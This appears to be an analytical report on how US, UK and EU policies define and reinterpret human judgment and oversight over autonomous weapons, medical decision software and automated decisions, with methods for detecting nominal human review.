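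"Clarification" is a mostly fair description. Horowitz's statement that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements" is accurate about who approves a weapon, but it omits the wider exemption, which means fewer weapons need approval. But the new text was public, so anyone could see this by comparing the two versions.

A year later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the department interpreted its 2023 policy "as allowing the replacement of human beings with human judgment". At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions. The 2023 revision did not change the substance of the sentence on human judgment, so if the directive allows such a move now, it already did in 2012.

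### The 2018 explanation

In August 2018 the United States submitted a working paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons that explained its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the US mission's 2016 statement, the paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term". It added that the appropriate level can vary even between functions of the same weapon, because a computer may perform some of them better than a person.

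The paper also distinguished judgment from control. In the American view, people exercise judgment when they decide to use a weapon, and they do not have to control it manually afterward. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, describes the requirement as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

One of the paper's examples is stricter than this suggests. It describes an operator who has full control over a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve every strike it recommends. The United States conceded that this operator exercises little if any judgment. Critics of hurried approvals can therefore cite the American government's own account of its standard.

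Although the paper came six years after the directive, its reading looks like ordinary interpretation because the 2012 text supports it independently. The directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack "without further intervention", so it cannot have required an operator to control every attack by hand.

The same definition contradicts the Pentagon's statement to NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop. An unnamed official's remark to a reporter cannot tighten a directive, so it is better evidence of how the Pentagon wants people to understand its policy than of what the policy requires.

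Britain and NATO have also avoided fixing a level of human involvement. The Cove quotes a British framework that promises "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since a person can be involved in a decision that someone else makes, so the second half of the phrase may limit the promise made in the first.

NATO's 2021 principles on military AI require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase closely follows a 2020 American principle that the 2023 directive reproduces. Neither NATO phrase mentions the use of force.

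### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has not released the joint targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026. The main public evidence is a Bloomberg report of 25 June, which most people know through other outlets' summaries. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reproduces the report's central quotation, which describes a future evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Amoussou similarly contrasts current procedures, in which a human operator starts each action, with systems in which AI could start certain steps under supervision.

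The quotation does not identify the actions that an AI system might "initiate". They could include turning a satellite's camera towards a road or launching a missile. Wondrasek then describes a commander with a few seconds to veto an attack, but that description is the article's own and is not quoted from the doctrine. The quoted passages also include a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Until the Pentagon releases the text or someone leaks it, outsiders can establish only that the doctrine describes a human monitoring some actions that a machine has started.

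An official assured Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. In Amoussou's French version, the official denies both that the tools select targets and that they strike them. If the official's English words were "do not select and strike", the official may have denied only that the tools do both, which would be consistent with a tool that selected targets for an officer to strike. The assurance was also about tools in use at the time, while the doctrine describes systems that may come later. The official added that military leaders keep control of each engagement, which is a firmer commitment than anything in the directive.

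The doctrine is probably compatible with the directive, which has always allowed some weapons to attack while an operator merely supervises, so it is hard to call the doctrine a disguised amendment. But it seems to change the normal case from a person who starts an action to one who watches it. The institution that the standard restrains made this change on its own and did not publish it. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from operations. That is plausible, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the result.

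### A new directive within 90 days

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated by 3 September. The memorandum also requires an annual review. The update must fit the memorandum's broader policy of adopting AI faster and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not use the phrase "human judgment". A system that a person only supervises could meet this definition. If the new directive explained "appropriate levels of human judgment" by reference to controllability, the phrase could stay the same while its meaning shifted towards monitoring. The memorandum does not order this change, but it would be the first thing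 to check for in the new directive.

The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention targeting. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never be public.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would protect American troops and foreign civilians if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Horowitz, who was less worried, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

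By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a reissued directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Meanwhile, work has continued on the forces that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes plans for a new command that the defense secretary had proposed two months earlier.

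### The phrase in the decision inventory

The inventory below compares what the 2012 directive, the 2018 paper and the quoted parts of the 2026 doctrine require of a person. "Unknown" marks steps that the published quotations from the doctrine don't cover.

| Step | 2012 directive | 2018 working paper | 2026 doctrine, as quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the class of target | Left open | Left open | Unknown |
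| Nominate | Not mentioned | Left open | Left open |
| Verify | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Weigh civilian harm | Required, perhaps only once | Required, perhaps only once | Unknown |
| Authorise | Required, perhaps only once | Required, perhaps only once | Left open |
| Set time and area | Required for time | Required | Unknown |
| Abort | Left open | Not mentioned | Left open |

The marks for the 2012 directive reflect its other provisions as well as the core phrase. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, which includes weighing civilian harm. It also requires weapons to finish an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, so the commander must have had some limit in mind. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but the directive does not require anyone to watch for reasons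 to use them.

Neither the directive nor the paper requires a person to nominate or verify each target. Only the mark for authorising loosens in 2026, and the official's assurance about control of each engagement suggests the opposite. This evidence does not show that the Pentagon has removed a step the directive reserved for humans, mainly because the directive reserved so few.

Critics have a stronger case if they use a different baseline. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes in full. This is an assurance about authorising strikes, and it doesn't include the qualifier "appropriate". A later system that fired on targets no person had approved would break the assurance even if it satisfied the directive.

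The Pentagon's approvals would be better evidence than any of this, because they show which weapons its officials decided allow enough human judgment. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Operating procedures can also determine how much human judgment the use of a weapon requires. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. As of 2023, according to the company's chief executive, an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. A military could remove that step by rewriting a procedure, without changing the drone or any policy text. The 2023 directive guards against this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon more autonomously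 than it was approved for, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a commander had obeyed.

### Whether one phrase can do the work

The Pentagon has a respectable reason to prefer a flexible phrase, since the time available to decide varies so much. A warship under missile attack could be sunk if its crew had to follow a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a building. Loosening the rule to suit the ship would permit careless strikes on buildings.

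Defenders add that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. Global Security Review cites the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which gives commanders the final say on targeting and acceptable risk. Analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review the proposed strike before it reaches the commander. If the defenders are right, the directive's loose wording matters less, because more specific rules below it keep people in charge.

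The directive already treats missile defence separately in its rules on which weapons need senior review. Its drafters could likewise have set a minimum human role for each kind of use, so the argument from missile defence does not show that a single phrase must cover everything. The argument from command responsibility is stronger, but it depends on manuals that the military can rewrite and on the commander having a real choice when the decision is made.

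Speed makes that choice harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, cites both commanders' assurances about human decisions and sworn testimony of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Officers may have had longer than that for each target if many teams worked at once, but slow deliberation at that rate would have required a lot of people.

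A newer objection concerns agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool for the American military. Suppose an agent analyses video and radio traffic, identifies a convoy as carrying rockets, rates it worth attacking, and gives a commander three ranked ways to do so. The commander picks the first. A person has made the final decision, as Cooper promised. But the software proposed the target unprompted and interpreted the evidence to identify the convoy, and the commander never saw the convoys it filtered out.

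Commanders have always relied on staff officers to filter intelligence and write up options, and no general in 2003 studied the raw reports from 2,000 people. That is a good reason not to require the commander to take every step personally, but it is a weaker defence of replacing the staff with software, because the staff were people too. A captain who doubted that the trucks carried rockets could say so, and her name was on the assessment. When software replaces the staff, the commander's part may look unchanged while the human judgment beneath it disappears. An inventory should therefore record whether any person takes each step, as well as what the last person in the chain does.

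Mistakes can also occur well before the final approval. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A commander who weighed the strike carefully but trusted the label would have made the same mistake. The incident alone does not show that AI caused the error.

The directive may not reach any of these earlier steps, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An agent that recommends a target for an ordinary guided bomb is arguably just planning software, and the bomb is not autonomous. It is unclear where such tools fall, according to Just Security. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this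 a "big change". If the directive never covered the software that chooses targets, the Pentagon does not need to reinterpret "human judgment" to automate that choice.

### "Hostilities" over Libya

In 2011 the US government reinterpreted a limit on its use of force that was unrelated to AI. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies when a president sends forces into "hostilities", a term it does not define. The president must report to Congress and end the forces' involvement within 60 days, unless Congress authorises it or the president certifies a need for up to 30 more days.

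American forces began attacking Libyan targets on 19 March 2011. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May without authorisation from Congress, and the operation continued. In June the Obama administration told Congress that the remaining American operations did not amount to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading before a Senate committee on 28 June, arguing that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. NATO allies were flying most of the strikes by then and the United States had no ground troops in the fighting, but American drones were still firing missiles.

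Koh had some precedent, since government lawyers had told Congress in 1975 that "hostilities" meant American units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. But the House committee that worked on the resolution in 1973 had chosen "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it considered the word broader. The *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had disagreed with the White House's conclusion, but the president still adopted Koh's reading.

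Neither Congress nor the courts overruled the president. In June the House voted against authorising the operation, but on the same day it also voted against a bill to restrict the operation's funding. In October a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten House members because they lacked standing, without deciding what "hostilities" meant. The operation ended on 31 October, and the executive branch had a new precedent for reading the term narrowly.

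Remote weapons made that reading easier to defend. If "hostilities" depends largely on the danger to American forces, a country that fights with drones can kill as many people as before and still stay below the threshold. Remote weapons therefore weakened the statute's limits, even though its text had not changed since 1973. The Obama administration did at least publish its reading and send Koh to defend it before senators who disagreed, whereas the Pentagon has not published the doctrine in which AI "initiates actions".

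## Reading guidance and standards issued by regulators

Regulators publish most of their interpretations, so changes are easier to find than changes in unreleased military doctrine. It can be harder to tell how much legal force a change has, because the same sentence about human review has a different effect depending on how the regulator adopts it. An agency can explain a statute's phrase in guidance, promise not to enforce part of the statute, write binding rules under it, or rely on technical standards drafted by outside committees.

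### How binding each instrument is

Guidance sets out how a regulator reads the law and what it expects people to do. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on software that advises doctors, opens with a notice that it is "not binding on FDA or the public". A company may take another approach that satisfies the statute, and "should" in the document marks only a recommendation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Companies still follow guidance closely because it shows when the agency is likely to act against them.

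A regulator exercises enforcement discretion when it announces that it does not intend to enforce a requirement in certain cases. The requirement remains law and the regulator can change its mind, but until it does, the requirement has little practical effect.

Delegated regulations are binding law that a minister or agency makes under a power from the legislature. A court may disagree with guidance, but it must apply a regulation unless the regulation exceeds that power. Statutory codes of practice fall between guidance and regulations. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is preparing one on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law.

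Technical standards are detailed specifications from standards bodies, whose committees usually include engineers from the companies concerned. They are voluntary, but a law can reward companies that follow them, as the EU's AI Act does.

### American software that advises doctors

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

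The last condition is a human-control standard under which the agency does not have to check the software's reasoning if a doctor can. If the doctor can't, the software is a device, and the agency will often review it before sale. The condition concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without checking it does not breach the condition.

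One product from the 2026 guidance shows how the agency's reading has changed. It is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP.

In its September 2019 draft, the agency asked mainly whether such a program only informed the doctor's decision, and whether its maker had explained the logic and sources in terms a doctor could understand. If both were true, the risk score would probably have been exempt. If the maker had kept the logic hidden, the agency would have regulated the program because heart attacks are serious. For less serious conditions, the draft offered enforcement discretion even if the doctor could not review the basis for the program's output.

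The final guidance of September 2022 was stricter. It treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output rather than a recommendation, so the program failed the third condition no matter how well its maker explained it.

Under the January 2026 guidance, a specific output still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The heart-risk program is the FDA's first example of such software.

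| | 2019 draft | 2022 final | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the heart-risk program | Probably exempt if explained | Regulated device | Device in principle, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules |
| What the exemption or discretion asks of the doctor | Be able to follow the logic and sources | Nothing, since this program cannot qualify | Be able to review the basis of a single answer, with time to do so |
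| Outside check before sale | None if exempt | The agency, where device rules require it | None |

*The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes the change as a relaxed interpretation of the third condition, but the agency kept most of its interpretation and stopped enforcing the consequences. The distinction matters more to companies than to doctors who will use the program in the near term, because a later administration could resume enforcement without changing its reading of the statute.

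When software gives a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options to compare, her job changes because she has to think of the alternatives herself. In several of the guidance's examples, she is expected to review, revise and finalise the output. The guidance does not settle who decides that only one option is appropriate, but in practice the maker decides first, when it designs the software.

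The FDA still requires detailed disclosure from makers under the fourth condition. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor has enough time and training, but the maker does not adequately disclose which parts of the patient's record the software uses, how the training cases were distributed, or which variables drove the recommendation. The FDA would regulate that product as a device because the doctor cannot review the basis for the recommendation without this information.

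The FDA treats urgent decisions separately. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance excluded time-critical software under the third condition, and that the agency has now moved this limit to the fourth. The limit fits the statute better there because, although Congress did not mention time, a doctor with a few seconds can't independently review anything. The agency also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. If the heart-risk program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would be a device that the agency intends to regulate. But Covington points out that the agency has still not explained where "time-critical" begins.

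Despite the move, the 6 January version still excluded time-critical software under the third condition in at least one place, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The agency deleted the reference on 29 January as a "minor correction", so a citation to "the January 2026 guidance" needs to include the day.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA issued the January guidance without first seeking public comment, which they call unusual for more than minor changes. Anyone can comment now, but the agency may not act on the comments until it next revises the document. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can reach the market without FDA review.

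The Cures Act provides a formal way to tighten the exemption. After notice and a comment period, the health secretary can bring a type of software back under regulation by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In January, the agency loosened its approach with much less procedure than the Act requires to tighten the exemption.

### Britain's power to define "meaningful human involvement"

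Britain has replaced its version of GDPR Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

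The Act also formally amended the rules that apply after that finding. Organisations no longer need an exception to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, though tighter limits apply where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must inform the person affected, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result. A human reviewer who used to take part before the decision may now become involved only after a complaint.

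Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations providing that, in the cases they describe, "there is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement". The regulations could tighten the standard, for example by ruling out approvals that take less than a minute. They could also loosen it, for example by treating an official who sees a summary screen for each benefit claim as meaningfully involved. The agency would then no longer owe those claimants the four safeguards, even though the wording of Article 22A had not changed.

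Such regulations would redefine the term with Parliament's authority, not reinterpret it. A court can reject a reinterpretation as a mistaken reading, but a minister using Article 22D doesn't need to claim that the words already mean what the regulations provide. The phrase "to be taken to be" lets the regulations treat involvement as meaningful even if an ordinary reader would disagree, much as the amended road traffic convention "deems" a car to have a driver. A critic could argue that the minister chose badly or exceeded the power, but could not fairly call the regulations a secret amendment.

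Both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations made under this power. Separate regulations about the safeguards can add measures, supplement the existing requirements or rule out inadequate measures, but they cannot amend the article that lists the four safeguards. This protection is stronger than in an earlier bill. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, objected in March 2024 that the earlier bill allowed ministers to vary safeguards as well as add them (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Article 22D sets no similar minimum for "meaningful human involvement" itself.

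By November 2024 Jones was the minister introducing the new bill. She assured the Lords that human involvement "must be meaningful or else it does not count" (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2024). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, objected that the bill let the minister "redefine what ADM [automated decision-making] actually is" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*). Both were right, because the bill let the minister change the default that Jones had described.

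Parliament's approval may be a weak check. The House of Commons had not rejected any such regulations since 1979, according to delli Santi (2025) in *DUA Bill*, a briefing for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. There is still a case for the power. Lord Chris Holmes noted that the phrase had caused uncertainty and that few court cases had addressed it. Regulations could clarify it in months rather than the decade that litigation might take.

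The same section of the Act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. For the police, a minister's regulations on human involvement "may amend section 50A", which contains the definition itself. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an analyst had that opportunity and ignored it. The British standard for human involvement therefore depends on which body makes the decision.

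### What the ICO thinks the phrase means

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March, interprets the phrase in the ordinary sense, without relying on any ministerial regulations. Under the draft, a human reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, have authority to change it, understand the system through suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system is not enough either, because designers do their work long before anyone applies.

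According to Rijo, the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. In the draft, organisations "must" make human involvement active and ensure it happens before the decision takes effect. The draft uses "should" for the five criteria and the advice to keep records.

The ICO presents the new law as a clarification of its earlier position, which is mostly fair. Its earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, defined a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome". Read literally, almost any human influence would take a process outside that definition. But the same page required involvement to be more than a "token gesture", and a 2019 ICO blog post repeated the European guidelines' test of authority and competence. The 2026 draft is more explicit about checking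 every decision, and it does not assign any of the reviewer's work to a machine.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a report on recruitment, describes a manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one. A green candidate in the same process may get a genuine human decision. Most of the employers the ICO contacted thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

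That finding casts doubt on a figure in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft's impact assessment. Only 1% of British businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and the assessment infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The employers in the recruitment report would also have said they did not use it, and the ICO thought many of them were wrong.

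A strict definition also does not guarantee that a human decides. Under the ICO's guidance, employers can either review every candidate properly or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. An employer could therefore stop glancing at the red candidates and still comply, as long as it provided the safeguards. Those candidates would gain a right to challenge the result but lose the little human attention they had.

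The guidance is provisional. The ICO's *Technology* page listed the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its AI and automated-decision guidance "forthcoming".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026) summarises the requirement in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice.

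Nearly every item on this list describes something a person must be able to do. A loan officer who could override the software but never does may therefore satisfy the design requirement, and a decision inventory would list her ability to override as required and her use of it as left open. The Act as adopted in 2024 was more specific about identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum work. That number would be much harder to reinterpret than the word "effectively".

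In 2026 the European Commission consulted on draft guidelines about a neighbouring provision, Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk category. According to Bauer, if the person using hiring software cannot in fact overturn its output, the draft does not let a company claim this exemption on the ground that the software only does preparatory work for a human decision. Suppose a recruiter's screen shows only the applicants that the software kept. She chooses whom to interview but can't bring back anyone it rejected, so on this approach her presence would not take the system out of the high-risk category.

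The draft guidelines suggest how the Commission thinks about human oversight, though they do not interpret Article 14 and would not bind the EU's courts even in final form. Like the ICO, the Commission does not count a person who can't change the result, but the ICO also asks whether the person considered the case. The manager who glanced at the red candidates could have changed the result for any of them, so she would pass a test of ability alone, but she would fail the ICO's test because she only glanced.

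Technical standards are meant to turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can build to and auditors can check. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their work covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that people can oversee its system effectively.

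That presumption gives the committee's choices a lot of practical force. If a standard required a stop button and a training manual but no test of whether overseers notice errors, a company could probably secure the presumption without such a test. A court could still hold that Article 14 requires more, but someone would first have to bring a case against a company that had met the standard. The standards are also hard for outsiders to obtain, because standards bodies usually sell them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to release several standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.

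Delays to the AI standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. According to Bauer, the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement was a formal amendment, in force since 27 July 2026. As a result, Article 14 will have guidelines and perhaps standards before any authority can enforce it against a lender or employer. Those documents, rather than a court ruling, will probably give the first detailed account of what the article requires.

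### Applying the five questions

| Question | US medical software | UK automated decisions | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wording leave room for growth? | Yes, "independently review" is generic | Yes, and a minister may fill it | Yes, except for the two-person check |
| Which steps moved? | Comparing options, and the agency's check before sale | None under the ICO's draft; the Act moved human involvement from before some decisions to afterwards | None yet |
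| Who adopted the reading? | The agency | The ICO, though a minister can displace it | The Commission, in draft, on a related article |
| Was it public and open to challenge? | Public, but with no comment period beforehand | Public, with a consultation | Public consultation on the guidelines; standards are harder to see |
| Would the same result need an amendment? | Probably not | Not for the ICO's reading; the Act's own change did | Not for the draft; postponing the duties did |

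The American change is the hardest to classify. The Cures Act never required software to offer several options, so the 2022 guidance may have reserved a choice for doctors that Congress did not require. If so, allowing software to give a single answer could be a return to the statute. But the agency used enforcement discretion, so it did not have to defend that reading. The heart-risk program is treated as lawful in practice, although no one has settled whether the exemption covers it.

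In Britain, the ICO's draft is ordinary interpretation and makes the phrase more demanding. A future regulation under Article 22D could make it less demanding, with full legal authority. Anyone monitoring the British standard therefore has more reason to watch for such regulations than for small changes in the ICO's wording.

For the most part, the European guidelines and standards will be the first to specify what Article 14 requires. A weak standard might defeat the article's purpose, but it would not remove a step that an earlier interpretation had guaranteed.

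### Experts and the industries they regulate

Leaving these details to regulators has advantages. The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions draws on research about automation bias that the Cures Act does not mention, and it specifies doctors' independence more fully than the statute's wording does. The ICO learned about the neglected red candidates by asking employers how they used their tools. A legislature that wrote such details into a statute would often get them wrong and then take years to correct them.

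The objection is that companies have the most influence over the details. A software maker knows its product, could gain or lose money because of one paragraph, and can pay someone to answer every consultation. A patient or job applicant usually does not know the paragraph exists. The ICO (2026) said in its consultation notice that its guidance was aimed at data protection officers, compliance professionals and technical leads, although it welcomed responses from the public. Companies have an even greater advantage on standards committees, because the work is technical and slow and members generally need an employer who will pay for their time.

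The American case is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it. An industry coalition petitioned the agency in 2023 to rescind the 2022 guidance, and the 2026 revision gave software makers part of what they wanted. But the administration had changed by then, and a commissioner who wanted less regulation might have made the same changes without a petition.

The British case points the other way so far. In January 2026, two ministers asked the regulator for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation" (ICO, 2026). Two months later, it published draft guidance with a reading that many employers will find inconvenient. The final guidance will be a better test. If "every decision" becomes "a representative sample" after the consultation, the published responses may show who asked for the change.

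Unequal access to the courts is a more lasting problem than lobbying. A company that disagrees with a strict reading can challenge it in court when the regulator acts against its product. A patient who thinks a reading is too loose has far less chance to do so, because American courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce. She could sue after an injury, but she probably would not know that the agency had once intended to check the software. Judges are therefore likely to review readings that add human control more often than readings that remove it.

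The case for letting experts update a standard is strongest on matters of fact, such as how long a doctor needs to review a recommendation or whether managers look at low-scoring candidates. Technical experts have no special authority to decide whether a patient should bear the risk of software that nobody outside the company has checked. The regulator decided both kinds of question in the January guidance, without a comment period.

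Old versions of guidance can be hard to keep track of. The FDA added a history table to its guidance in January 2026, but warns that the table may leave out earlier changes. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still links to a PDF of the previous guidance, which the ICO will withdraw when it finalises the new text. Saving a copy before then would help readers show later what "meaningful" used to require.

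## Checking whether the human reviewer still decides

Saved copies of old guidance can show that a regulator changed its reading, but they can't reveal practice drift, which changes neither the text nor its official reading. For example, a benefits agency may still require an official to approve each claim, and its lawyers may still hold that approval means reading the file, long after officials have stopped doing so. This is nominal review, meaning approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise.

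To find out whether human reviewers still decide, an investigator has to examine what they do. Five measures help: how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the software, whether they catch planted errors, whether they can see the underlying evidence, and whether they can refuse without penalty. Each can mislead when used alone. The investigator also needs the same data from around the time the standard was adopted, because current data can show that review is nominal but not that it was ever better.

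### Time per case

Suppose the agency has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on claims. Together they have 10 × 6 × 3,600 = 216,000 seconds a day.

| Time per case | Cases a day, ten reviewers | Cases a day, each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 360 | 36 |
| 1 minute | 3,600 | 360 |
| 20 seconds | 10,800 | 1,080 |

Cutting review time from ten minutes to twenty seconds per recommendation lets the same reviewers handle thirty times as many under the same rule. Nobody has to order the cut, because if the agency buys software that produces 10,800 recommendations a day without hiring more reviewers, the existing ones must either work at that pace or fall behind.

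Outsiders can calculate the maximum average review time without seeing the agency's logs. If an agency reports 10,800 decisions a day and employs ten reviewers who each work six hours a day, the reviewers can spend an average of at most twenty seconds on each case.

That average may still be compatible with careful work. If 95% of the claims are trivial and take five seconds each, the reviewers have about five minutes for each of the other 540. A long average can also mislead, since a log of how long a file stayed open may include time when the reviewer wasn't reading it. It is better to have times for each type of case and compare them with how long a competent person needs just to read the file.

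### The reported twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, software that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (summarised in Longreads, 2024). +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes the twenty-second checks to intelligence officers rather than a single source, and adds that they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that the sources were unnamed and that *Fortune* could not verify their accounts.

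The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) quotes the military as adding that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, but points out that the military did not explicitly deny the twenty-second figure.

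A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, gives a fuller account based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. Vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours. But at the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some soldiers then attacked without any confirmation, and at times the only check was that the target was male. One person familiar with the work accepted the reduction as normal in war, but added that "then they sometimes cut all the work". The military told the newspaper that its tools had made a "human-led process" more accurate.

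Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. The investigation supports them on the usual length of a review, but it also describes checks that would hardly take three minutes. The twenty-second figure is probably true of some reviews early in the war, but it is poor evidence of the average. Halving the requirement was a decision, whereas skipping the remaining check was practice drift.

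Elliott tried working backwards from the number of targets. The military announced 3,600 in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. He thought it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that pace. But each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is not obviously reckless. A former military lawyer also objected in a comment on the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. These figures suggest haste, but they don't show that the review was nominal.

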